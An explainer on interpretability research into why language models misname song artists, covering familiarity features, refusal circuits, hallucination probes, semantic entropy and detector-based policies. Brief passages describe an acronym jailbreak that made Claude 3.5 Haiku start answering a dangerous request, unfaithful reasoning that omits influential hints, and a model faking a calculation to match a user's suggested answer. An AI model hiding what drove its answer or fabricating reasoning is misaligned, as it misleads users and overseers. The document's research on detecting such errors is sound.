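JumpReLU sets every value below a learned threshold to zero, so most entries of a(x) are zero. Each entry belongs to one row of W_dec, which is a direction in the residual stream. Researchers call the entry and its direction a feature. Training minimises

‖x − SAE(x)‖² + λ‖a(x)‖₀

The first term is the error of the approximation. The second counts the active features, and λ sets the penalty for each one. When few features are active at a time, each is more likely to correspond to something a person can recognise, such as reggae.

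The researchers collected 8,448 songs from Wikidata, along with films, cities and basketball players. For each song, they asked the model for details such as the artist, album, year and genre. They counted a song as known if the model got at least two right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong, and discarded the rest. A song could therefore count as known if the model got the year and genre right but the artist wrong.

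They then scored every feature at the last token of the name by

s = f_known − f_unknown

where the two terms are the shares of known and unknown entities for which the feature was active. A feature that was active for 90% of known songs and 10% of unknown ones would score 0.8. They looked for features that scored well on all four types of entity and found the best ones in the middle layers. One of these was active on the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine", and its counterpart for unknown entities was active on the invented "Turquoise Submarine".

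As a further check, they used 283 titles of songs released after the models' training data ended and repeated the analysis on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

| Share of new songs for which | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| the "known" feature was active | 6% | 22% | 13.4% |
| the "unknown" feature was active | 53% | 55% | 76% |

The features mostly behaved as expected, but in the Gemma models the "unknown" feature stayed inactive for almost half of the new songs. Some of these titles may also belong to older songs or be ordinary phrases, which would make them familiar even though the songs are new. Ferrando and colleagues acknowledge that the titles may overlap with the training data.

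### Changing what counts as familiar

To test whether these features affect refusals, the researchers added a feature's direction d to the residual stream:

x_new = x + αd

They did this at the end of the name and at the tokens that close the user's message, adding vectors about twice as long as the residual stream vector. They then put 100 questions about unknown entities to the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. It refused almost every time with the "unknown" direction added, and slightly less often than normal with the "known" direction added. For example, the model normally declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown, a made-up basketball player, but it invented an answer when the "known" direction was added.

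The researchers also changed the weights so that no part of the network could write to the "unknown" direction. The model then refused much less often. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and adding the "known" direction to Llama didn't reduce refusals.

The autoencoders were trained on the base versions of the Gemma models, which had not yet been trained as chat assistants. Chat training therefore seems to have used a distinction the models could already make.

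Familiarity also affects recall itself. Some attention heads in Gemma 2 2B move information about a song to the end of the question. For "Boombastic", they promoted words such as "reggae" and "Jamaican". These heads attended more to known names than to unknown names. Adding the "unknown" direction reduced their attention even to known names, and adding the "known" direction increased their attention to unknown names. So if a model mistakenly treats "Superstition" as unfamiliar, it may fail to retrieve Wonder's name even though it has stored the pair.

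### Refusal by default

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic found a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku using attribution graphs, which estimate how much each feature contributes to other features and to the next token. When the model completed a sentence about which sport Michael Batkin plays, it wrote "Pickleball", although it had learned nothing about him. When a user asked in a conversation which sport he plays, it replied that it had no reliable record of him.

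Conversations with a user activated a group of "can't answer" features by default, and the unfamiliar name Batkin activated them further. When the question was about Michael Jordan, features for familiar names and known answers suppressed the "can't answer" features, and the model answered "basketball". When the researchers strengthened the familiar-name and known-answer features in the question about Batkin, the model named an apparently random sport, sometimes chess.

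The mechanism can fail when a name is familiar but the requested fact isn't available. When the researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that other people wrote. Some of the "known answer" features were weakly active, and when the researchers suppressed these strongly enough, the model declined to answer. It also declined, without any intervention, when asked for a paper by a less famous researcher.

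A question about the B-side of Stevie Wonder's "Superstition" could cause the same error, because the artist and the song are both familiar to the model even if it hasn't stored the B-side's title. Training a model to decline questions about unfamiliar names wouldn't prevent this. The training would also need to include questions about famous songs and artists that the model can't answer.

The circuit is only a partial explanation. The researchers needed strong interventions to change the model's answers, and activating the features for unknown names didn't make it refuse to answer the question about Jordan.

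### Tests on other models

*The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026), a study of which people and projects models recognise, found that when models don't know a person, some often admit it, while others always write a confident biography.

 

A model that recognises a name as unfamiliar may still invent an answer. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) tested the chat version of Gemma 2 2B on questions about things that don't exist, such as the capital of Norlandia. The model's activations clearly distinguished these from questions about real places, but strengthening a feature for unfamiliar names by up to 50 times didn't make the model refuse more often. Moving the activations along the average difference between invented and real names even made it invent more answers.

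The researchers had more success when they took a direction that detects invented names and turned it 15 degrees towards one that promotes words typical of refusals, such as "cannot". The model then declined 73% of questions with obviously invented names and 60% of those with plausible invented names, such as who signed the Treaty of Valmora. It wrongly refused 1.8% of the real questions.

This seems to conflict with the results of Ferrando and colleagues, who made the same model refuse almost every time, but the methods differ. Ferrando and colleagues added a very large vector, using a feature they had selected because it worked across four types of entity. Galeone and colleagues amplified a feature in layer 22 of 26, which left few layers to act on the change. Until someone tries both methods on the same questions, it is unclear how strongly familiarity controls refusals.

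The refusal direction may also reflect wording more than knowledge. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) breaks this direction down into features in Qwen3-1.7B and finds features for apologies, hedges, formal phrases and typical refusal openings. The strongest features on the wrong-answer side were also active for right answers.

*Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) extends this research to a Polish model and checks its invented names against those of real people. A test with invented song titles would need a stricter check, because almost any short phrase may be the title of a real song.

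### The first token of a name

Once the model starts writing a name, its first token limits what can follow. Suppose a model gives Stevie Wonder a probability of 40%, Michael Jackson 25% and Michael McDonald 20%, and spreads the rest over artists with other first names. Wonder is the most likely artist, but "Michael" has a total probability of 45% as the first token. A program that always picks the most probable token will therefore write "Michael" and then most likely "Jackson". Comparing the probabilities of complete names would avoid this error:

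P(Michael Jackson) = P(Michael) × P(Jackson | Michael) = 0.45 × 0.56 ≈ 0.25

The numbers are invented, but the problem can occur whenever several candidates share a first token. The model may also settle on a wrong artist before it writes anything. *Distributional Semantics Tracing* (2025) looks for such a "point of no return" inside the network.

In longer answers, the model can still correct itself, but it may not do so immediately. Anthropic's researchers hid the key word of a dangerous request in an acronym, and Claude 3.5 Haiku began to answer. It finished a sentence before it wrote "However" and refused. Features for the start of a new sentence contributed to this switch, and the model kept answering for longer when the researchers told it not to use punctuation. A model that answers only "Marvin Gaye" has no next sentence in which to correct the name.

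Earlier mistakes can also affect later answers. *Old Habits Die Hard* (2026) examines how a conversation's history can keep a model in behaviour such as hallucinating or refusing. An experimenter could test this with songs by inserting a wrong artist into an earlier answer and checking whether the model repeats the name when the user questions it. Asking the same question in a new conversation would show whether the model gives the right name without that history.

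### What thinking adds

Any of the errors up to the first token can occur when a model names an artist directly. If the model thinks first, it can also write a false statement, such as that "Superstition" is on Gaye's album *What's Going On*, and then use it as a cue. The false statement may come from a failure of recall, for instance because the model associates Gaye's album more strongly with Motown in the early 1970s than it does *Talking Book*.

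The answer can also influence the thinking. In one of Anthropic's experiments, Claude 3.5 Haiku was asked to multiply a cosine by five, and the user suggested that the result was 4. The model couldn't calculate the cosine, so it worked backwards from the suggestion and wrote 0.8 as the intermediate result. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the written calculation changed to match. If a user says that "Superstition" is probably by Marvin Gaye, a model might likewise place the song on one of his albums. Correcting the album might then have little effect on the answer, because the user's suggestion would still be in the prompt.

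### Tracing a wrong answer to its cause

The table lists signs an experimenter could look for after a model has answered "Marvin Gaye". Some follow from the experiments above, and others are proposals nobody has yet tested on songs.

| Cause | Sign | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The model never stored the pair | It can't complete a passage about the song with "Stevie Wonder", and its wrong names tend to vary | Give it a document or let it decline |
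| It doesn't reach the stored pair | It completes the passage but fails the plain question | Let it think, or add related facts |
| It mistakes familiarity for knowledge | It also gives confident answers to unanswerable questions about famous songs, and declines when the experimenter suppresses the "known answer" features | Train it to decline such questions |
| Another artist has a stronger association | It keeps giving the same wrong name, but a year or album leads it to the right one | Specify the recording |
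| The first token leads to the wrong name | "Stevie Wonder" has a higher probability as a complete name than the answer it gave | Compare complete names |
| A false fact in the thinking misleads it | It answers correctly when the experimenter replaces the false fact with a true one | Check the facts before it answers |

A wrong name can have more than one cause. For example, a model may guess because it recognizes a song's title but has never stored who recorded it. A document would supply the missing artist, while training the model to decline more reliably would only stop the guess. A cue such as the album can help by making a stored name easier to retrieve or by weakening a competing name. To separate these effects, the experimenter would have to check whether the cue raises the probability of "Stevie Wonder", lowers that of "Marvin Gaye" relative to other wrong names, or does both.

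## Which internal signals can catch a wrong name, and when?

An experimenter can trace why a model wrongly named Marvin Gaye as the artist who recorded "Superstition" only if they know that the right answer is Stevie Wonder. A user who doesn't know the artist can't do this, so a practical detector has to work without the right name. It can use numbers from inside the network, token probabilities, or further answers to the same question. Some of these are available before the model writes anything, and others only after it has answered several times.

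Researchers usually report a detector's AUC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one. AUC is 0.5 for a detector that guesses and 1 for a perfect one. Some researchers also report how many errors a detector catches when it wrongly flags 10% of the right answers, which is closer to what a user would notice.

### After the title, before the name

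Once the model has read the title, its activations may already show that the song is unfamiliar. Gemma 2, for example, has features for known and unknown names, but the "unknown" feature stayed inactive for almost half of the songs released after the training data ended.

Attention gives another early signal, and researchers have tested it on songs. Yuksekgonul, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2023), in *Attention Satisfies*, noticed that Llama-2 models were more often right when the end of the question attended strongly to the name in it. For each attention head, they took the largest weight that the last position gave to any token of the name. Llama-2 7B has 32 layers with 32 heads each, so this yields a list A of 1,024 numbers per question. The predictor is then

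P(right) = σ(w·A + b)

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and the researchers fit w and b to answers they have already checked.

They asked the model for the performers of 2,813 songs from Wikidata and began its reply with "The performer is". The table compares attention with two simpler predictors. Confidence is the probability the model gives to the name it writes, and popularity is the number of Wikipedia editions and related sites with a page on the song.

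| | Llama-2 7B | Llama-2 13B | Llama-2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right performer | 22% | 24% | 44% |
| AUC of attention | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| AUC of confidence | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| AUC of popularity | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

Confidence detected wrong answers better than attention at every model size, and combining the two did not help for songs. However, attention is available earlier. In the 7B and 13B models, the attention weights from the first half of the layers were enough for most types of question, so a program could stop halfway and save about half the computing time on answers that would have been wrong.

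Low attention scores predicted wrong answers better than high scores predicted right ones. In the 7B model, nearly all answers in the lowest-scoring fifth were wrong, but so were 38% of those in the highest-scoring fifth. Some of these may not have been real errors, because the researchers counted an answer as right only if it began with the exact name in Wikidata. A correct artist under another name, or the singer of a well-known cover, would have counted as wrong.

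These models are old, and their low accuracy makes errors easier to find than in a current model. The experiment also doesn't show that a predictor trained on other names would work for songs. Yuksekgonul and colleagues fit a single predictor to seven types of question, but songs were one of them, and the predictor's AUC for songs still fell from 0.79 to 0.69 in the 70B model.

### While the model writes the name

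When the model writes "Marvin", the program running it can read the probabilities of that token and its alternatives. If "Marvin" had 35% and "Stevie" 30%, the model was almost as likely to write "Stevie". The model computes these probabilities anyway, so they require no extra computation, but they also reflect uncertainty about wording. A model may split its probability between "Stevie Wonder" and "The song was recorded by Stevie Wonder" without any uncertainty about the singer.

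A probe can look for the error itself. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes to recognise invented names, dates and citations token by token. For each token i, the probe computes

pᵢ = σ(w·hᵢ + b)

from the residual stream hᵢ about 95% of the way through the layers. The score of a whole name is the highest score among its tokens. This suits names in which only one part is wrong. If the right answer is Michael Jackson and the model writes "Michael McDonald", the first name is no reason for suspicion.

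The probe reads the vector at the name's own tokens, so the model has to generate "Marvin" before the probe can score it, but the program can still hold the name back before a user sees it. A linear probe adds almost no computation. The researchers also trained a stronger version with LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices to the model's layers. The table gives the AUC and, in brackets, the share of errors caught when the detector flags 10% of right answers. TriviaQA answers are short, while LongFact prompts call for long, detailed texts.

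| | TriviaQA, Llama-3.1-8B | TriviaQA, Llama-3.3-70B | LongFact, Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty about the next token (entropy) | 0.94 (86%) | 0.84 (55%) | 0.71 (30%) |
| Linear probe | 0.92 (76%) | 0.95 (86%) | 0.87 (65%) |
| Probe with LoRA | 0.97 (91%) | 0.98 (95%) | 0.90 (72%) |

Questions about who recorded a song are most like those in TriviaQA. On that dataset, plain uncertainty did slightly better than the linear probe for the small model but much worse for the large one. Confidence was also less informative for songs in the largest Llama-2 model than in the smaller ones. Larger models may make more of their errors confidently, or they may avoid the errors that are easy to detect, leaving the harder ones. Either way, a confidence threshold that works for a small model may not work for a frontier model.

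The LoRA version changes the model it monitors, which may change the model's answers, so Obeso and colleagues added a penalty for changes in the output. With a suitable penalty, Llama-3.1-8B behaved almost as before, and the AUC on long texts was still 0.89. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) instead replaces the linear formula with a small neural network and reports better detection than linear probes.

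The quality of such a probe depends on its labels. For the long texts, Claude 4 Sonnet searched the web for every name and marked whether it found support. A human checker agreed with 84% of a sample of 50 labels. The procedure found 81% of errors planted in texts but also marked 16% of the unchanged items as wrong. The researchers treated a name as invented even when the search found too little information. A true statement about an obscure B-side could therefore get the wrong label, and a probe trained on enough of these would learn to flag obscure names.

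Probes trained on long texts lost less than 0.05 in AUC when tested on short answers, while probes trained only on short answers trailed by about 0.10 on long texts. The LoRA probes also worked on text from other models, usually with an AUC within 0.02 to 0.04 of the original. A company could therefore use an open model to check the answers of a commercial assistant whose weights are private, though it would have to run a second model. The probes worked less well when the model that wrote the text was larger than the open model reading it, perhaps because the open model hadn't learned the relevant facts.

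These tests change the length of the text, the subject or the model. None of them checks whether a probe trained on authors, directors and companies also works on recording artists. The probes detected wrong solutions to maths problems with an AUC of about 0.87, which suggests that they pick up something more general than invented names, but this is only indirect evidence that they would work on songs. Galeone and colleagues' 2026 experiments with invented names don't test this either, because crediting "Superstition" to Marvin Gaye is an error involving a real song and a real artist.

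### After the answer

A program that can afford to wait can ask the same question several times. If a model answers "Stevie Wonder" once, "Marvin Gaye" once and "Jeff Beck" once, at least some of these answers are probably guesses. The difficulty is that different wordings can mean the same thing. Semantic entropy deals with this by grouping the answers by meaning before it measures how spread out they are:

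SE = −Σ p(c) log p(c)

where p(c) is the share of answers in group c. Suppose that ten answers consist of four "Stevie Wonder", two "Little Stevie Wonder", three "Marvin Gaye" and one "Jeff Beck". Counting every wording separately gives an entropy of 1.28. Grouping the two versions of Wonder's name reduces it to 0.90, which reflects only the disagreement about who recorded the song. If all ten answers are "Marvin Gaye", the entropy is zero.

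Sampling catches unstable errors but misses a strong wrong association that produces the same name every time. In Obeso and colleagues' comparison, semantic entropy had an AUC of 0.91 on TriviaQA for the 8B model and 0.81 for the 70B model. It did no better than uncertainty about the next token, although it required several answers to each question. But it needs no access to the model's internals, so a user could apply it to any assistant. A variant trains a probe to predict semantic entropy from the activations, which takes less computation but loses some accuracy.

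Further samples can also supply other candidates, and the model's activations may rank these better than its output does. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, tested this with about 1,700 questions on Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. The questions asked for spouses, manufacturers, authors and the record labels of artists, but not for the performers of songs. For each question, the researchers sampled 1,000 answers and had another model mark which were right. If the reference answer was missing, they added it. They then measured knowledge as

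K = correctly ranked pairs / all pairs

where each pair consists of one right and one wrong answer, and a pair counts as correctly ranked if the right answer gets the higher score.

They compared several ways of scoring the candidates. One is the probability that the model would generate the candidate. Another, P(True), is the probability that the model replies "True" when shown the question and a candidate. The internal score comes from a linear probe on the model's activations as it reads the same question and candidate. The table shows the results when they asked Gemma which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine that is also called the B58.

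| Candidate | Probability of generating it | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses (right) | almost 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo (right) | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | almost 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | almost 0 | almost 0 | 0.002 |
| Correctly ranked pairs | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

The model would normally answer "BMW", but the probe ranked both right answers above every wrong one. Across all three models and four relations, the probe measured more knowledge than any output-based score. Its advantage over the best of these scores averaged 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma.

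In 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer first even though the model hadn't produced it in 1,000 attempts. That is about one in six of the questions that the model got wrong every time. Random guessing would match that rate if there were only six candidates, but 1,000 attempts at a hard question normally produce many more. The researchers had trained the probe on right answers to which the model assigned the highest probability and on wrong ones from more random sampling, so the probe could have learned merely to prefer likely answers. But such a probe would have ranked "BMW" first.

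An error detector has to decide whether to accept a single name, which is slightly different from ranking several. In the Volvo example, a cut-off of 0.5 would rightly reject "BMW" but would also wrongly reject "Volvo Buses". The program needs another candidate to compare the answer with, and finding one may take many samples. When Gekhman and colleagues had the probe choose the best of 1,000 answers, accuracy rose only from 21.2% to 23.7%. It reached 32.0% when the right answer was always among the candidates. For songs, a music catalogue could supply candidates that the model fails to generate, but if the catalogue lists the performers, the probe is unnecessary.

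### What the written reasoning shows

A model that immediately answers "Marvin Gaye" leaves no reasoning to read. If it writes out its reasoning first, a user can check whether it placed "Superstition" on the right album. But the text may not show when or why the model settled on a name.

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied when a model's final answer can be detected during its thinking, using DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. They trained a probe to predict the final answer from the activations up to any point in the thinking. A linear probe on a single token did little better than chance, so they used one that weights and combines the vectors from all the tokens so far. They also cut off the thinking at various points and made the model answer. Separately, they had Gemini 2.5 Flash read the text so far and report whether the model had committed to an answer.

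On MMLU questions, which mostly require recall, the probe could accurately predict the final answer from the start, well before the text revealed it. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, its accuracy improved gradually as the model wrote. The researchers measured the difference between how the probe's accuracy and Gemini's accuracy changed during the thinking. For DeepSeek-R1, this difference was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For gpt-oss-120b, the two values were closer, at 0.435 and 0.227.

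In one case, DeepSeek-R1 wrote that it needed to recall the meaning of "New World Order" and went through all four options three times. The probe had predicted its final choice with over 90% confidence from the beginning. A model could similarly write several sentences about Motown after its answer, Stevie Wonder, was effectively fixed.

All these questions were multiple-choice, so the model only had to recognise the answer. Nobody knows whether the probe could read an artist's name as early when the model has to recall it. The probe also predicts the model's answer, right or wrong, so an early prediction of "Marvin Gaye" wouldn't show whether he was the correct artist.

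Frequent changes of mind in the text are still a weak sign of uncertainty, and they can be spotted without a probe. DeepSeek-R1 reconsidered, backtracked or had a sudden realisation in 2.0% of its steps when the probe's confidence stayed at or above 90% throughout, and in 4.5% otherwise.

Models also leave out what influenced their answers. Boppana and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Yanda Chen and others, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, in which reinforcement learning at first made the written reasoning more faithful, but improvement stopped well short of complete faithfulness. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint influenced the answer of one of 12 open models. The model acknowledged the hint in its thinking but not its answer in 55.4% of these cases, and in neither in 11.8%. If a user suggests Marvin Gaye and the model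 agrees, the thinking may therefore be more informative than the answer, but sometimes neither will mention the suggestion.

Thinking can also make other signals less reliable. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models* (Cheng, Su and colleagues, 2025) compared how well detectors worked when models were and weren't prompted to reason step by step. In a first experiment with multiple-choice questions, the prompting raised the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small reasoning model, from 67% to 88% on science questions. But the model also assigned much more confidence to its wrong answers, and the AUC of its token probabilities fell from 0.78 to 0.70.

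They then tested eight detectors on open questions and summaries. In 440 of 768 combinations of model, dataset, prompt and detector, the AUC fell when the model reasoned first. About half would have fallen by chance if reasoning made no difference, which weakens this evidence. Methods that compare several samples generally degraded less than those that ask the model about its own answer. For example, one model gave the wrong title for Walter Matthau's first film, and its stated certainty rose from 0.2 to 1.0 after its reasoning mentioned "reliable sources". When the model was sampled repeatedly, 3 of 15 answers still named the right film.

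AUC may fall because reasoning corrects the obvious errors and leaves those that were always hard to detect, so the fall doesn't prove that reasoning hides errors that were visible before. The number of undetected errors matters more to a user than AUC. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gets 200 of 1,000 artists wrong without reasoning and a detector catches 80% of these errors, which leaves 40 undetected. If reasoning reduces the errors to 120 but the detector then catches only 60% of them, 48 go undetected. If it catches 70%, 36 do. Experimenters should therefore report the number of undetected errors as well as AUC.

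### What a J-lens reading could add

The J-lens could provide a signal even when the model answers directly. If the right name was "Stevie" and the lens listed it prominently in the middle layers, but the model then wrote "Marvin", this would suggest that the model had come close to retrieving the right name. The lens might also list an album the model was using as a cue. During thinking, it could show whether a name was active before it appeared in the text.

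But the lens shows which words an activation makes the model more likely to say, and these can be wrong. If a model strongly but wrongly associates "Superstition" with Marvin Gaye, the lens might list only "Marvin", just as it might list only "Stevie" when the model is right. The basic lens also has trouble with names of several tokens, which would limit its use.

Researchers don't appear to have tested the J-lens as a detector of wrong artists. A simple test would take a thousand songs, record how far the name the model gives is ahead of its nearest alternative in the lens's list, and compare the AUC of this lead with that of the output probabilities. Because the output probabilities take less compute to obtain, the lens would be useful as a detector only if it caught errors they missed. The comparison should also include a linear probe trained on the same layers, because it can use information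 that the J-lens doesn't translate into words.

### Do probes detect falsehood or unfamiliarity?

Models know less about obscure songs, so a probe that detects only obscurity will find many errors, but it will miss a confident wrong answer about a famous song, which users may be least likely to check. There is some evidence that internal signals can reflect popularity. In Yuksekgonul and colleagues' experiments, attention weights predicted basketball players' popularity with a rank correlation of at least 0.65. Obeso and colleagues acknowledge that their approach is limited when an answer wrongly connects two real things. "Marvin Gaye recorded 'Superstition'" is an error of this kind.

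An invented example shows how good such a probe could look. Suppose a model is asked about 500 famous songs and gets 25 wrong, then about 500 obscure ones and gets 175 wrong. A probe that flags every obscure song and no famous one catches 175 of the 200 errors and has an AUC of 0.73. But it can't tell right answers from wrong ones within either group, because it gives every song in the group the same score.

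Measured results suggest that real detectors do more than this. For songs, attention had an AUC of 0.88 in the smallest Llama-2 model, compared with 0.74 for popularity. But Wikipedia popularity only roughly measures how often a model has seen a song, so attention might do better partly because it measures the same thing more accurately. The TriviaQA results are stronger evidence, since wrong answers to trivia questions are usually the names of real people and places. Even there, the probe may recognise that the question is about something obscure.

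*Inside-Out* comes closest to answering the objection because it compares candidate answers to the same question. The subject is the same for every candidate, so its familiarity can't explain why the probe ranks Volvo Buses above BMW. Some answers can still be more familiar than others, but BMW is a well-known name. At least some models therefore contain information about whether a particular name fits a particular question.

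An experimenter could test whether this holds for songs by pairing thousands of well-known titles with the right artist and with other famous names, some of which have a real connection to the song. "Superstition", for example, could be paired with Stevie Wonder, Marvin Gaye and Jeff Beck. The AUC could then be computed separately for hits, minor singles and B-sides. If a probe did well overall but poorly among the hits, the objection would apply to that probe.

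### When to think and when to search

A detector is useful only if a person or program acts on its warnings. Suppose a model names the artists of 1,000 songs and gets 200 wrong. A probe that catches 80% of the errors and flags 10% of the right answers would flag 240 answers, 160 wrong and 80 right, and miss 40 errors. These numbers are invented, but Obeso and colleagues' linear probe did slightly better than this on trivia questions with the 70B model.

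The program could withhold the flagged names, let the model think about them, or search the web. Assume that thinking corrects 40% of wrong names but makes 5% of right ones wrong, and that searching corrects 90% of wrong names but makes 1% of right ones wrong.

| What the program does | Wrong names given | Extra work |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts every name | 200 | None |
| Withholds the flagged names | 40 | None, but it also withholds 80 right names |
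| Thinks about the flagged names | 140 | 240 rounds of thinking |
| Searches for the flagged names | 57 | 240 searches |
| Searches for every name | 28 | 1,000 searches |

Searching only for the flagged names removes most of the errors with about a quarter of the searches. But the share of flags that are false alarms depends on how common errors are. If the model got 20 of 1,000 hit songs wrong, the same probe would flag 114 names, and 98 of those flags would be false alarms. If it got 600 of 1,000 obscure songs wrong, the probe would flag 520 names, with 40 false alarms.

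Withholding answers can lose more correct ones than in this example. Obeso and colleagues had Llama-3.3-70B stop and decline whenever a token's score exceeded a threshold. On SimpleQA, the model normally attempted about 80% of the questions and got fewer than 30% of those right. Lowering the threshold made its remaining answers more reliable, but substantially reducing errors meant losing about half of the right answers. The researchers consider this impractical for everyday use.

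If the detector gives a reliable probability p that a name is wrong, the program can choose the action case by case. Let r be the chance that thinking or searching corrects a wrong name, d the chance that it spoils a right one, and c its cost as a fraction of the harm a wrong name does. The expected benefit is

pr − (1 − p)d − c

and is positive if p is greater than (c + d) / (r + d). With the same invented rates, and costs of 0.01 for thinking and 0.20 for a search, thinking is worthwhile when p is above 13%. Searching becomes the better choice above about 33%. The program should therefore accept a name with a 5% risk, think about one with a 20% risk and look up one with a 60% risk.

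This rule requires scores that match real error rates, which a high AUC doesn't guarantee. A detector could rank every error correctly and still assign a 5% risk to names that are wrong a third of the time. Cheng and colleagues found that scores usually matched real error rates less well after the model had reasoned. A program that uses a detector to trigger thinking should therefore adjust the scores separately for answers given before and after thinking.

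A model can also judge whether it needs to think or search. P(True) is a simple version of this, and in *Inside-Out* it was the best output-based score, though the probe did better. Asking the model to state its certainty as a number worked poorly. Since reasoning can raise a model's stated certainty in a wrong answer, it seems safer to ask before the model argues for a name.

Boppana and colleagues also used a probe to decide when a model should stop thinking. When DeepSeek-R1 stopped as soon as the probe was 95% confident, it kept 97% of its accuracy on MMLU and used 68% fewer tokens. On GPQA-Diamond, a threshold of 80% also kept 97% of the accuracy and halved the tokens used. The paper's abstract reports savings of up to 80% on MMLU and 30% on GPQA-Diamond. For recall, stopping early would also give the model less opportunity to invent facts to support a wrong name, but the model might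 stop before a cue had brought up the right one.

The choice between thinking and searching also depends on whether the model has stored the artist, which a warning alone doesn't show. In the WikiProfile tests, thinking helped much more with facts that a model had stored than with facts it hadn't. A program could use a probe to score several candidate artists for a song. If one scored much better than the rest, the model has probably stored that name, and thinking might help the model recall it. If all of them scored about equally badly, searching would be better.
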